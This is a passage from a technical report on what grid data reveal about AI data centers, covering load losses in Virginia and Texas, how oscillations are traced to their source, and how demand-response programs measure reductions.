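Dominion's two blocks add up to 200 MW more than the fall in its zone. Some battery systems may have returned their load to the grid before the second block dropped off. Those sites would count in the first block but would no longer reduce the zone's total. Other customers' demand may also have risen, or Dominion may have calculated the blocks by a different method.

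The times are harder to reconcile. PJM's load had already fallen 3,779 MW by 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's recorded time for the second block. The first block would explain only 2,970 MW. Either the second block dropped off earlier than Dominion's timeline indicates, the first was larger than 2,970 MW, or the two companies' time stamps don't match. Dominion warns that its findings may change.

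ACE doesn't measure lost load directly. Leaving out small corrections, and counting exports as positive, its formula is:

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) + B × (frequency − 60 Hz)

B is a fixed number, in megawatts per hertz, that represents the area's share of the response to a change in frequency. When load disappears, surplus power flows to neighbouring areas and frequency rises, so both parts of the formula increase.

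The peak of 3,928 MW is measured from zero. Because PJM had been short by 246 MW beforehand, the actual change was 4,174 MW. Net exports rose by 3,185 MW, so if the export schedule was steady, the frequency part of ACE added roughly 990 MW. That estimate is approximate because the first export reading came 30 seconds after the first ACE reading, when the line had already faulted.

Exports rose by less than load fell, probably in part because power plants inside PJM automatically reduced their output as frequency increased. Estimating the lost load from the change in exports would therefore give too low a figure, while using the change in ACE would give one that is too high.

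Published accounts don't always state which measure they use. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* puts the loss at roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to Dominion's first block alone. PJM's November announcement gives a figure of nearly 3.9 GW, which is close to the fall in Dominion's zone.

The fall in demand in Dominion's zone is probably the best single estimate of how much data-center load dropped off the grid, because it covers the affected area and excludes changes in demand elsewhere. Adding up recordings from each site's delivery point would give a better estimate, but neither company has published them.

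### Estimating the loss from frequency

Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so someone far from Virginia could have detected the event without any data from PJM. But frequency gives a less accurate estimate of the event's size.

In 2024, a loss of about 1,500 MW raised frequency to 0.047 Hz above its normal value. The 2026 peak was 0.092 Hz above normal. If the same relationship had held, the 2026 loss would have been:

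1,500 × 0.092 / 0.047 ≈ 2,900 MW

That is about a quarter below the 3,800 MW that PJM reported. Frequency may not have started at exactly 60 Hz in both cases, and the response depends on which power plants are running. The second block of load may also have disconnected after the plants had begun responding to the first. A frequency recording alone can't show whether the missing load belonged to data centers.

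### ERCOT's count of load losses

Smaller events are much more common, especially in Texas. ERCOT (2025) identified 13 events between 2020 and 2023 in which one or more large loads fell significantly after a grid fault. An ERCOT presentation (2024) lists 19 more from November 2023 to November 2024.

All 19 events involved cryptocurrency mines. They occurred in three areas of Texas, where 12 mines had approval to use a combined 1,645 MW. In one event, the voltage on one phase fell to 49 percent of normal at a mine in central Texas, and the mine's load fell by about half, from 248 to 125.6 MW.

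Sites respond differently to the same dip. Yazdanpanah (2025), an engineer at ERCOT, gives examples of large loads that reduce their power by 10 percent and others that reduce it by as much as 40 percent. An operator therefore can't tell from the depth of a dip how much load to expect to lose.

A later ERCOT update, in conference slides published by NERC (2026), covers events from 2023 onwards, most of which again involved only cryptocurrency mines. On 24 June 2025, oil and gas sites dropped along with cryptocurrency mines, and three other events each involved a single industrial site with electronic motor drives. A sudden drop after a fault therefore isn't enough to identify a load as a data center.

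These counts exclude customers who lost power because the utility disconnected their supply line. ERCOT is looking for loads that dropped off even though the grid could still have supplied them.

Several things could have contributed to the increase from 13 events in four years to 19 in about one. Many new mines and data centers have connected since 2022, and ERCOT may also have become better at finding such events. In November 2024, ERCOT (2024) was still collecting event data from utilities and checking that they had suitable recorders, so the true number may be higher in every period.

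The trend continued after that, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services. He cites a NERC report that found no sign of improvement in ERCOT's count. The report also counted two data-center losses above 1,000 MW across NERC's territory in 2025, and many above 100 MW. The February event in Virginia is presumably one of the two larger losses.

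### Why models couldn't predict the losses

Grid planners simulate faults to estimate how much load or generation they might lose. But their models couldn't predict how 25,504 MW of the 33,282 MW of data-center load that NERC assessed in 2026 would respond to a fault.

To model a data center, planners need to know the voltage at which each UPS transfers, how long it waits, when it returns the load and whether the site counts disturbances. Without these settings, they have to use general assumptions. Savalia describes two such assumptions, and the July 2024 event shows how much the choice between them matters.

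ERCOT tells planners who are unsure about a site to assume in simulations that it disconnects and doesn't return if the voltage stays below 75 percent of normal for at least 20 ms. All six dips in July 2024 were deeper and longer than that, so a model with this setting would have disconnected every affected data center at the first dip, when most of the lasting loss of load actually came at the third.

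NERC's May 2026 alert gives the example of a relay that disconnects a site after 30 seconds at 85 percent of normal voltage. Every dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, so a model with only this relay would have predicted no loss of load.

ERCOT's deliberately cautious assumption and NERC's illustrative relay both lack a counter for voltage dips, so they could not reproduce what happened. Even a model with accurate voltage thresholds would fail to reproduce it if it treated each dip separately.

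High voltage also makes these events harder to simulate. If PJM's account of the 2026 event is correct, a simulation would first have to predict the 2,970 MW loss, then calculate the resulting rise in voltage, then work out which other sites would drop off the grid. An error in the predicted loss would carry over into the voltage calculation.

### What a load transfer reveals about a site

When a data center transfers its load off the grid, the drop in its grid demand gives a lower limit on how much power it was using. If demand falls from 90 to 5 MW, the site was using at least 85 MW before the transfer. This can be useful when the operator hasn't disclosed the site's size, although someone with access to its SCADA or meter readings would already know its demand.

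Dominion gives maximum loads of about 4,248 MW for the data centers around Loudoun County and 2,186 MW for those around Prince William County. The two groups may have peaked at different times, so together they were using at most 6,434 MW on the morning of 22 July. If all of the 3,869 MW came from these data centers, at least 60 percent of their load left the grid.

How a site leaves the grid and returns also gives clues about its backup equipment. Returning within seconds suggests batteries, while staying off for several minutes or hours suggests a rotary system, a counter or a decision by staff. The number of dips before the load leaves can help tell these apart.

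These records don't show what the computers were doing, because the backup equipment responds to grid voltage regardless of what software is running. Savalia notes that a static switch, which electronically changes a data center's power source, operates within a fraction of a cycle. If an AI training cluster and a bank's servers had identical backup systems and used the same amount of power, their load transfers would look the same from the grid.

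A revenue meter can't distinguish a load transfer from a shutdown, and its event log may have no entry for voltage dips as short as those in Virginia. An investigator could instead check whether other data centers in the area dropped at the same time. If dozens dropped just after a line fault, a load transfer would be by far the most likely explanation. If only one site dropped and there was no disturbance on the grid, the investigator would need that site's generator records and computing logs.

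New rules should make these transfers less common. Ride-through requirements took effect in Texas in August 2026, and PJM has asked FERC to let similar rules begin in January 2027. PJM's proposal covers computing sites of 50 MW or more and would give existing sites at least a year to comply. NERC expects to include its own minimum requirements in a reliability standard in 2027.

Sites that comply will stay connected through more disturbances, so outsiders will have fewer chances to infer backup designs from grid records. But utilities will probably learn more about those designs directly, because NERC asked planners in its May alert to collect each facility's UPS settings, the conditions under which it reconnects and how quickly its load can rise or fall.

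## How is an oscillation traced to the load that causes it?

Control-room software can detect a sustained oscillation within seconds. Finding the source is harder because the largest swing may be hundreds of miles from it. The best-tested method calculates how energy flows through the grid at the oscillation's frequency, then follows that flow back to a substation. This method has a good record of finding faulty power plants, but there is much less evidence that it can find data centers.

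### Natural and forced oscillations

Generators on a connected grid behave a little like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, such as the loss of a line, groups of generators swing against each other at natural frequencies called modes. Damping, the grid's resistance to this motion, makes the swings die away. In a forced oscillation, a piece of equipment pushes on the grid at regular intervals, and the swings continue until the pushing stops.

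*Online Oscillations Analysis at ISO New England* (Maslennikov, 2022) reports that almost all the sustained oscillations observed in New England were forced and came from generators. It also lists loads that cycle up and down as a possible cause.

How long an oscillation lasts is a clue to whether it is natural or forced. In a natural oscillation with damping ratio ζ, each cycle is e^(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times the size of the one before. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) gives a damping ratio of 12.9 percent for one important mode, which makes each cycle 44 percent as large as the last. With this damping, a natural oscillation that repeats every four seconds would shrink by more than 90 percent within 12 seconds. A forced oscillation can continue for hundreds of cycles, although a poorly damped natural one can also last a long time.

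Resonance occurs when the pushing matches the frequency of a mode. In the simplest model, this multiplies the grid's response to a slow push by 1/(2ζ), or about 4 at a damping ratio of 12.9 percent and 17 at 3 percent. NERC gives three conditions for strong resonance:

- The forced oscillation is close in frequency to a mode.
- The mode is poorly damped.
- The source is in a part of the grid that moves strongly in that mode.

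The main oscillation modes are at 0.16 to 0.33 Hz in the eastern grid, 0.24 to 0.42 Hz in the western grid and 0.6 to 0.75 Hz in Texas. These all fall within the typical frequency range for training cycles. NERC advises against turbine controls that repeat an action every 1.25 to 10 seconds, which is almost the same as the range of training iteration lengths.

Resonance also explains why the largest swing may be far from the source. Each mode has its own pattern, with some generators swinging a lot and others hardly at all. A disturbance in one place sets off the whole pattern, and the generators that swing most may be in another state.

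*Oscillation Source Locating Tool at ISO New England* (Maslennikov and Litvinov, 2017) describes a simulated western grid in which one generator causes a 0.86 Hz oscillation. The largest power swing is not at that generator, since the swing elsewhere reaches 275 percent of the swing at the source. Without resonance, looking for the largest swing works well and can use SCADA data, according to Maslennikov (2017).

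### Detecting an oscillation

Detection usually starts with a short window of PMU data. At 30 reports a second, a 60-second window contains 1,800 readings of the power on a line. Software subtracts the average and any slow trend, then calculates a spectrum, which shows how much of the remaining variation occurs at each frequency. A 60-second window can separate frequencies about 0.017 Hz (1/60 Hz) apart.

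The next step is to compare any peak in the spectrum with the background. Suppose random changes in load have a standard deviation of 5 MW, and an oscillation rises and falls by 1 MW around its average. The oscillation would be almost impossible to see in a plot of the readings. If the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, the ratio of the peak's height to the average noise level is:

(number of readings × amplitude²) / (4 × noise²) = (1,800 × 1²) / (4 × 5²) = 18

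A peak that high would almost never arise by chance. Real grid noise tends to be stronger at low frequencies, so a fair comparison sets the peak against the signal at nearby frequencies or on the same line at quieter times.

Analysts then check whether the peak persists as the window moves forward. ISO New England, the grid operator for the six New England states, uses software that updates its results every five seconds. Maslennikov says the software reliably detects oscillations larger than the background noise, but bad PMU data can cause false alarms.

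The final check is whether the same oscillation appears at several sites. Coherence measures how consistently two signals move together at a given frequency:

coherence = |Sxy|² / (Sxx × Syy)

Sxx and Syy are the strengths of the two signals at that frequency, and Sxy is the strength of their shared variation. Coherence lies between 0 and 1. Analysts must average over several windows, because a single window always gives a coherence of 1. With ten separate windows, two unrelated noise signals would reach 0.6 only about 0.03 percent of the time.

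High coherence shows that two places are part of the same oscillation, but it doesn't show which one is causing it. Two substations will also be coherent if both are responding to a third.

### Following the energy

Maslennikov and other engineers at ISO New England developed the dissipating energy flow method to find the source of an oscillation. According to ISO New England's *ISO-NE has developed a groundbreaking software solution* (2019), they published it in June 2017 and put it into round-the-clock use that September.

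The method relies on how equipment responds to a swing in grid frequency. A device that draws more power when frequency is high, and less when it is low, damps the swing by absorbing energy from it. One that draws more when frequency is low pushes the frequency down further, which adds energy to the swing.

For each line, a PMU at one end measures current, voltage and frequency. The software calculates real and reactive power, filters out everything except a narrow band around the oscillation's frequency, and computes:

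W = ∫ 2π ΔP Δf dt + ∫ ΔQ d(Δ ln V)

- W is the dissipating energy that has flowed along the line since the start of the window.
- ΔP is the oscillating part of the real power flowing into the line.
- Δf is the oscillating part of the grid frequency at the PMU.
- ΔQ is the oscillating part of the reactive power flowing into the line.
- Δ ln V is the oscillating part of the natural logarithm of the voltage.

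W fluctuates as it grows or shrinks, so the software fits a straight line to it and uses the slope, called the DE coefficient. A positive slope means that dissipating energy flows away from the PMU along the line, so the source is behind the PMU. A negative slope means that the source is further along the line. Dissipating energy is a mathematical quantity that describes the oscillation, not the energy that a utility bills for in megawatt-hours.

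An example grid has three buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. Generators at buses 1 and 2 each send power along a line to a data center at bus 3. The data center's load swings by 50 MW either side of its average. Generator 1 supplies 20 MW of that swing and generator 2 supplies 30 MW.

If voltage is steady and the lines have no resistance, only the first part of the formula matters. The grid frequency tends to be low when the load is high. The part of its swing that is exactly opposite to the load has an amplitude of 0.005 Hz, so the frequency swing in the formula is −0.005 Hz. The slope is then π × power swing × frequency swing.

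| PMU location and direction | Power swing | Matching frequency swing | Slope of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1, towards bus 3 | 20 MW | −0.005 Hz | −0.31 |
| Bus 2, towards bus 3 | 30 MW | −0.005 Hz | −0.47 |
| Bus 3, into the data center | 50 MW | −0.005 Hz | −0.79 |

All three slopes are negative, so dissipating energy flows out of the data center and into both generators, in the opposite direction to ordinary power. The slopes for the two lines add up to the data center's slope, apart from rounding. If generator 1 were the source, the slope at bus 1 would be positive.

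### How reliable is the energy method?

In Maslennikov and Litvinov's tests, the method found the source in all 23 simulated cases and in more than 30 real events in New England. In one of these events, it distinguished a generator with a failed control system from two others running under the same conditions at the same plant. By 2022, ISO New England had processed more than 1,200 alerts, and Maslennikov reports that the method was right every time the source was known. These results come from the method's developers and provide little evidence of its accuracy for alerts whose source nobody confirmed.

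The theory behind the method assumes that lines have no resistance and that loads draw constant power. *Using Passivity Theory to Interpret the Dissipating Energy Flow Method* (Chevalier, Vorobev and colleagues, 2018) shows that under these assumptions ordinary loads neither absorb nor supply dissipating energy, while generators with normal damping absorb it. But a resistive load can absorb or supply it, depending on the timing of the voltage swings around the load.

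This problem appeared in real data from an area near Boston. During 17 oscillations over about a month in 2018, the area's loads appeared to supply energy even though the source was elsewhere. The false flow was apparently no more than about a tenth of the flow from the true source. A weak flow out of a data center therefore isn't good evidence that the data center is causing an oscillation, especially if a stronger flow is coming from somewhere else.

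### The oscillation of 11 January 2019

An oscillation on 11 January 2019 showed the value of a source-locating tool. A faulty steam turbine in Florida made the whole eastern grid oscillate for about 18 minutes. The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW from peak to trough at 0.25 Hz. Power flows in New England, more than 1,000 miles away, swung by about 50 MW.

According to NERC, the cause was a bad connection to a voltage transformer, which made the turbine's controls underestimate its electrical output. The controls closed the steam valves to keep the turbine from spinning too fast. The output dropped, the apparent mismatch between mechanical and electrical power disappeared, and a timer allowed the valves to reopen. The false reading then restarted the cycle, which repeated about every four seconds.

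The frequency matched a natural mode, and Florida's grid swings strongly in that mode, so two of the three conditions for strong resonance were present. The third condition is poor damping, but this mode was well damped, which limited the resonance.

Operators in many control rooms noticed the oscillation, some through PMUs and others through SCADA or calls from power plants. But most of their tools couldn't find the source. The hotline between regional coordinators was also out of service, so they had to phone each other one at a time, and some of the information they passed on was wrong. The plant's own staff ended the oscillation by shutting down the turbine. Others didn't confirm the source until several hours later.

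During the event, ISO New England's software sent an email that correctly placed the source outside New England, in the direction of New York. The software used PMU data only from New England, so it could not trace the oscillation to its source in Florida.

The voltage swing at one substation doubled during the event, from about 4 to 8 kV, while the turbine's swing stayed the same, and NERC couldn't explain why. A distant second generator kept oscillating for about ten seconds after the turbine shut down, which NERC attributed to poorly tuned voltage controls. Someone with data only from around the second generator could easily have blamed the wrong plant.

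NERC recommended tools that cover the whole eastern grid. Berkeley Lab's *Eastern Interconnection Situational Awareness Monitoring System (ESAMS)* describes a real-time notification system that researchers demonstrated in early 2022.

### The source-location contest

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE and NASPI, a group that promotes the use of PMUs, held a contest to compare source-location methods. Teams received simulated PMU data from a 240-bus model of the western grid. The data included noise, missing samples and gaps in PMU coverage. In each of 13 cases, teams had to identify the area, bus, type of equipment and type of controller responsible for the oscillation.

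*IEEE-NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest* (Wang and Maslennikov, 2021) describes 13 simulated cases. The source was a load in one case, two cases had two sources, and another had an oscillation whose frequency varied. In nine of the 13, the largest power swing wasn't at the source. That proportion doesn't show how often this happens on real grids, because the organisers searched more than 1,000 simulations for cases that would defeat existing methods.

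Twenty-one teams submitted answers. Two tied for first place with 110 points, close to a perfect score, while the median was 55. Follum, Maslennikov and Farantatos concluded in *IEEE/NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest* (2021) that energy-based methods worked best, but that implementation details could be critical. Maslennikov helped develop one of those methods, although the organisers say they tried not to favour any approach.

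The results are encouraging for tracing oscillations to data centers because the cases included a load and most of the difficulties of a real investigation. But the organisers' presentation gives only total scores, so it doesn't show how many teams found the load.

### Simulated data centers on two grids

In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu simulated how AI data centers would affect a 179-bus model of the western grid (WECC) and a 140-bus model of part of the eastern grid (NPCC). Each data center had a capacity of 1,000 MW. They treated 80 percent of this as steady load and 20 percent as fluctuating AI work, mostly from one large training run whose power draw cycled at between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz.

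| Model grid | Data centers' share of load | Largest swing in grid frequency, peak to trough |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 11.5% | About 0.2 Hz |
| Western, with generator inertia halved | 11.5% | More than 0.4 Hz |
| Western, with generator inertia halved | 34.5% | About 0.5 Hz |
| Northeastern | 10.8% | About 0.1 Hz |

Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed. Less inertia made the oscillations larger, but resonance mattered more. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators in the western model with renewable sources, inertia fell further, but the oscillations were smaller than in the original case. The replacement had removed a natural oscillation mode at 1.06 Hz, close to the rate of the training cycles.

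These swings are probably too large to be realistic. A swing of 0.2 Hz moves frequency about 0.1 Hz above and below normal, and these swings would repeat about every second. The loss of about 3,800 MW of load in July 2026 raised frequency by roughly 0.1 Hz. Both models also contained unstable modes, which are oscillations that would grow from a tiny disturbance without any forcing. Maslennikov says natural oscillations in New England are almost always well damped. The simulations are better evidence of which conditions make oscillations worse than of how large the oscillations would be.

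In these results, the coherence between data-center demand and grid frequency was above 0.6 around 1 Hz, so comparing the two records would have revealed a link. At lower frequencies, coherence was weak because unstable modes greatly amplified small fluctuations. A peak in the grid-frequency spectrum may therefore reflect one of the grid's own modes more than the cycle of any training run.

The location of data centers also affects the oscillations they cause. Ko and Zhu found that spreading data centers out made the oscillations worse by exciting more modes, although they had expected a cluster to cause the largest oscillations. Spreading them out also produced an oscillation near 0.5 Hz, which Ko and Zhu attribute to an interaction between two faster modes. An investigator could therefore search for a data center with a 0.5 Hz cycle when there isn't one.

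In Ko and Zhu's simulations, smoothing the data centers' power draw reduced the oscillations much more effectively than adding damping to generators. They did not test whether any source-location method could find the simulated data centers.

### Oscillations inside the power equipment

A data center's electronics can also amplify a fluctuation before it reaches the grid. *Dynamic Modeling of Data-Center Power Delivery for Power System Resonance Analysis* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) models the path power takes from the grid to the servers, through a rectifier, a capacitor, an inverter and the servers' power supplies. Several of these stages have controllers that react to changes in voltage or current.

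The controllers affect one another, so the whole chain has natural modes of oscillation. Zhao and Zhao find that changes in server load at certain frequencies can excite these modes and amplify the oscillation sent into the grid, which could then be stronger at the delivery point than in the computing load.

Electronics can also oscillate without a rhythmic workload, as in ERCOT's 23 Hz case. An investigator could trace either kind of oscillation to the same data center, but could tell them apart by changing the workload's cycle. If the oscillation's frequency changed with it, the computing would be the likely source; otherwise, a control problem would be more likely.

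### Finding a real data center

Dominion has traced oscillations in the field to data centers, including the 0.4 Hz swings in Virginia. It had about a year of PMU data, which probably made the task easier than finding an unknown source from a few distant sensors.

Vendors now sell tools that trace oscillations to their source. *Synchrophasor-Based Monitoring, Analysis & Mitigation of Large Data Centre Load Impacts* (Khan, Vadivel and Ashton, 2026) describes GE Vernova software that monitors data centers' grid connections for oscillations and identifies the substation or equipment responsible. The presentation explains how the software works but gives no example of it identifying a data center as the source during a real event.

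### Too few sensors

The energy method can fail if there is no PMU near the source. *An Online Data-Driven Method to Locate Forced Oscillation Sources from Power Plants* (2022) tests this on the 179-bus western model by removing the measurements from the generator that caused the oscillation. None of the other generators showed a clear outward flow of dissipating energy, so the energy method found no source. Two other methods wrongly identified generators at two different buses, where measurements were still available.

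An analyst could still use PMUs on the surrounding lines to narrow the search to the area between them. ISO New England had about 100 PMUs in 2022, enough to monitor its whole 345 kV network. A data center on a lower-voltage line might share its nearest sensor with many other customers.

More analysis can't always make up for missing measurements. *Identifiability Limits of Forced Oscillation Sources in Power Systems* (2026) examines whether the available data are enough, even in principle, to identify a single source. Suppose two data centers share a substation and the only PMU is on the line that feeds it. If either site could have produced the recorded oscillation, no method can tell from that PMU's data which one did. A PMU at each site's delivery point would show which site was the source.

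### Similar frequencies and changing cycles

Two training runs that cycle at 0.50 and 0.51 Hz are hard to separate. An analyst needs a window of about 100 seconds (1 divided by the 0.01 Hz difference) to see two peaks in the spectrum. In a shorter window the peaks merge, and the energy method measures the combined effect of both runs. If the runs are in data centers at opposite ends of a line, their energy flows along that line could even cancel out.

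Longer windows help only if the cycles are steady, and a training run's iteration cadence can drift. If the frequency changes by r Hz per second, it moves by r × T during a window of T seconds. The resolution of the spectrum is 1/T, so the best window is roughly the one at which the two are equal:

T = 1/√r

A drift of 0.01 Hz per minute limits the useful window to about 77 seconds and the resolution to about 0.013 Hz, which is too coarse to separate the runs at 0.50 and 0.51 Hz. But if each data center has its own PMU, drift can help, because an analyst can check which site's oscillation changes frequency at the same times as the grid's.

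### Faster oscillations

To test the effect of PMU filtering, the contest organisers added a case that gave teams the same event as measured by different classes of PMU. Eleven of the 13 teams reached the same answer with each class. The organisers had expected filtering to have little effect below 1 Hz.

PMUs record faster oscillations as weaker than they are, so Maslennikov recommends synchronised measurements with at least 200 samples a second. He thinks a version of the energy method could work for these oscillations if it used the voltage and current waves directly and accounted for the sidebands on both sides of the grid frequency. *Synthetic Point-on-Wave Dataset for Benchmarking Subsynchronous Oscillation Source Localization Techniques* (Gill Estevez, Maslennikov and Wang, 2026) presents simulated waveform data for testing such methods.

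### From a substation to a workload

Even when the energy method finds the right substation, that substation may supply several data centers. PMUs on the individual feeder lines could narrow the search to one building. If a colocation company runs that building, its own meters might identify the tenant whose load is swinging, provided they sample fast enough to capture the oscillation.

The investigator would then know who was drawing the power but not why it was oscillating, because a training run and a badly tuned power supply could both produce dissipating energy flow in the same direction.

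## What do demand response programs add?

Demand response programs pay or require electricity customers to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. The grid operator sends the instruction at a known time, so it can see how a data center's load changes in response. The response puts a lower limit on how much the site can cut and shows how fast it can do so. It usually doesn't show whether the computers slowed down or the site started its own generators.

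### Measuring power that a site didn't use

In a typical paid program, the data center agrees in advance to reduce its demand by a certain amount, often through an intermediary called an aggregator. When power is short, the grid operator or utility instructs the data center to make the reduction. The payment depends on how much less electricity the site used than it would have otherwise.

A meter can't measure that directly. The program therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of what the site would have used without the instruction:

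claimed reduction = baseline − metered use

A common way to set a baseline is to average the load during the same hours on recent comparable days. Suppose a data center has to cut its load from 4 to 7 p.m. On the previous five weekdays, it averaged 96, 102, 98, 104 and 100 MW in those hours, so its baseline is 100 MW. If the meter shows an average of 76 MW during the event, the claimed reduction is 24 MW, or 72 MWh over the three hours.

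But if a 6 MW job had finished at noon that day, with no other work waiting, the site would have used only 94 MW even without the instruction, and the true reduction would have been 18 MW. A baseline about 6 percent too high would therefore have overstated the reduction by 33 percent.

Any error in the baseline carries over in full to the claimed reduction, so small cuts are the hardest to measure. If a site cuts its load by 5 MW but its baseline is 6 MW too high, it will appear to have cut 11 MW. Meter error matters much less, because most of it cancels out when the baseline and the load during the event come from the same meter.

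Some programs adjust the baseline to match the load just before the event. In this example, the site would already have been running about 6 MW below its usual level at 3 p.m., so the adjustment would correct the error. But the adjustment also gives customers a reason to raise demand once they know an event is coming. A data center that moved 10 MW of work into the early afternoon could raise its baseline by 10 MW.

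Baselines work especially badly for a new campus that is still growing. If a campus used 60 MW last week, uses 120 MW this week and then cuts its load to 90 MW, last week's baseline would show a 30 MW increase instead of a 30 MW reduction.

### Loads that ERCOT dispatches

ERCOT can check some responses without a baseline because it tells customers called controllable load resources (CLRs) how much power to use. According to Springer's *Integrating Large Flexible Loads*, ERCOT's dispatch software calculates a new base point for each CLR every five minutes. The base point is the level in megawatts at which the load should run.

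ERCOT's *Leveraging Load Flexibility for Grid Reliability* (2026) states that these loads must send real-time telemetry. An older ERCOT guide, *Path to Load Participation in SCED* (2014), specifies data every two seconds, or 150 readings in each five-minute dispatch interval. The data include the load's consumption and how quickly it can rise or fall.

Demand response programs add the grid operator's instructions and the customer's own figures for how fast its load can change. If a site's load falls from 200 to 150 MW just after its base point (the load it is instructed to run at) falls by the same amount, the instruction is a good explanation for the drop. The programs may record consumption only slightly more often than ordinary SCADA already does.

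Operators of controllable loads can also submit bids for how much they are willing to pay for power, which give a rough idea of what the computing is worth. If a GPU draws 1.5 kW, running it for an hour costs $1.50 in electricity when power is $1,000 per MWh. A company that earns $3 from that hour would want to keep computing, while a cryptocurrency miner that earns 20 cents would have stopped long before the price got that high.

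ERCOT tests loads before they can provide these services and retests them every year. ERCOT also has a procedure for non-controllable load resources, which respond to an electronic message or to a relay that disconnects them when grid frequency falls too low. Those relays need recertification every two years. These tests can show how a site responds even in a year without an emergency.

Springer says the overwhelming majority of large loads in Texas don't take part in the five-minute dispatch. Some cut their consumption when prices rise, without telling ERCOT. More may join the dispatch through the provisional controllable load resource, a category Texas added in June 2026. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) lists ramp-rate requirements for these loads and a form in which customers commit to register. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) describes the category as part of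 the state's response to the rush of data centers seeking grid connections.

### Emergency programs and faster services

Emergency programs require less data. ERCOT's Emergency Response Service pays customers to stand ready to cut their load. Enel, an aggregator, says customers must keep enough load running to deliver the promised cut and must prove in a yearly test that they can. A successful response to a real emergency counts as that test. Outside winter, ERCOT can normally call on a customer for no more than 12 hours per program season, so a quiet year may produce only one response to study.

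An old comparison by NAESB, which writes business standards for the energy industry, lists telemetry as the measurement for Texas loads that provided reserves, and a calculation after the contract period for the emergency program that preceded the current one. Interval data are good enough to settle the payment for a cut that lasts hours, but not to show how fast the load fell.

PJM's regulation service, at the other extreme, uses small, continuous adjustments to keep supply and demand matched. Emerald AI (2025), which sells software for controlling data centers' power use, says its platform made a computing cluster follow a PJM regulation signal that updates every four seconds. That amounts to 900 instructions an hour, far more than an emergency program is likely to send in a year.

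PJM may soon have more customers that can cut their load on request. In orders issued in June 2026, FERC asked about flexible service for large loads. PJM and five other grid operators then proposed new rules for these customers. Holland & Knight reported in December that comment periods were still open.

### Compulsory cuts in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires some large customers to cut their grid demand in an emergency. Its connection standards have a default threshold of 75 MW. Customers above that threshold must tell their utility about backup generators that can't export power but can supply at least half of the site's demand. The utility passes this information to ERCOT.

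Once ERCOT has used nearly all available market services, it can have the utility order these customers to start their backup generators or reduce their load. Either response relieves the grid, so the utility doesn't need to know which one the customer chose.

For most sites that connect at transmission voltage after 2025, utilities must also have a way to curtail the load during firm load shed, when they disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout.

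The law also creates a voluntary service that pays customers of at least 75 MW to draw less power from the grid, with at least 24 hours' notice. They could do this by reducing their load or switching to backup generators, according to Utility Dive. The service excludes customers that already curtail when wholesale prices rise. Many of them would presumably have cut their load anyway, so paying them would add little reduction.

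Some orders require a site to shut down completely, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much of its computing could easily have waited. In July 2026, Texas regulators considered a case in which large computing loads share a site with an existing generator. The companies wanted to cut only enough load to offset the power the generator no longer supplied to the grid. White & Case reports that the regulators rejected this and sided with ERCOT, which had warned that developers could pair large computing loads with token generators to avoid most curtailment.

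### The Phoenix trial

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in which Emerald AI's software reduced the power used by a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs at an Oracle data center. The GPUs ran a mix of training, inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose).

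Each job had a tag showing how much it could slow down. Some jobs had to run at full speed, while others could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average speed over three to six hours. The software could limit the GPUs' power, pause jobs or move them to fewer GPUs. Training jobs had to save a checkpoint before they paused or moved.

Two local utilities asked for a 25 percent cut from the cluster's average power, held for three hours, with a 15-minute ramp at each end. Power also had to stay below its earlier level when the event ended. The cluster met these requirements on 1 May and 3 May. Colangelo and colleagues report that in 33 experiments with 212 jobs, the software always achieved the required reduction and kept every job within its limit.

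The software cut power by 25 percent in two ways. On 1 May it paused some jobs and moved others to fewer GPUs, without limiting the GPUs' power. On 3 May it limited the GPUs' power and paused jobs. Someone who could see only the cluster's total power would have had trouble telling which method the software used.

The total also only partly shows how flexible the work was. In one of the trial's four job mixes, inference jobs that had to keep their full speed occupied 14 of the 32 servers. If every server had been using the same power before the cut, the other 18 would have had to reduce their use by 44 percent to lower the total by 25 percent. An outsider would learn that at least a quarter of the load was flexible, but not how close the flexible jobs were to their limits.

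This was a small trial, and most of the paper's authors worked for Emerald AI. At a typical limit of 400 watts each, the GPUs used at most about 102 kW, so a 25 percent cut saved no more than 26 kW, or 0.026 percent of the load at a 100 MW site. The software also had power and performance profiles of each job beforehand, which a company might not have for a new training run.

The researchers measured GPU power with Nvidia's monitoring software. A utility meter for the whole site would usually show a smaller percentage reduction. If GPUs use 60 percent of a site's power and nothing else changes, a 25 percent cut in GPU power lowers the site's load by 15 percent.

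### Later trials and agreements

The Phoenix trial is part of DCFlex, a research program run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI's *DCFlex Data Center Flexible Load Initiative* (2026), a presentation to PJM members, lists more than ten demonstration sites in the United States, London and Paris. According to Sweeney (2025), the tests differ in how long an event lasts and whether the data center gets a day, hours or minutes of notice.

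In London, Emerald AI and its partners tested AI computers belonging to Nebius, a cloud company. EPRI's *DCFlex* reports that the site cut its load by up to 30 to 40 percent within seconds, without disrupting critical work. National Grid, which owns transmission lines in Britain, announced the results in March 2026. A cut that fast would be easy to see in SCADA data.

Google and Duke Energy are testing flexible cloud computing at Lenoir, North Carolina, in another DCFlex project. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) also cites Google's announcement that it had signed 1,000 MW of data center demand response. That is far more than anything in the Phoenix trial, but the total doesn't show which jobs would move or slow down.

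### Generators or slower computing?

Suppose a data center that uses 100 MW receives an instruction to reduce its grid demand to 75 MW. It could respond in several ways:

| Response | Grid import | On-site generation | Site's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers slow down | 75 MW | 0 MW | 75 MW |
| Generators start | 75 MW | 25 MW | 100 MW |
| Both | 75 MW | 10 MW | 85 MW |
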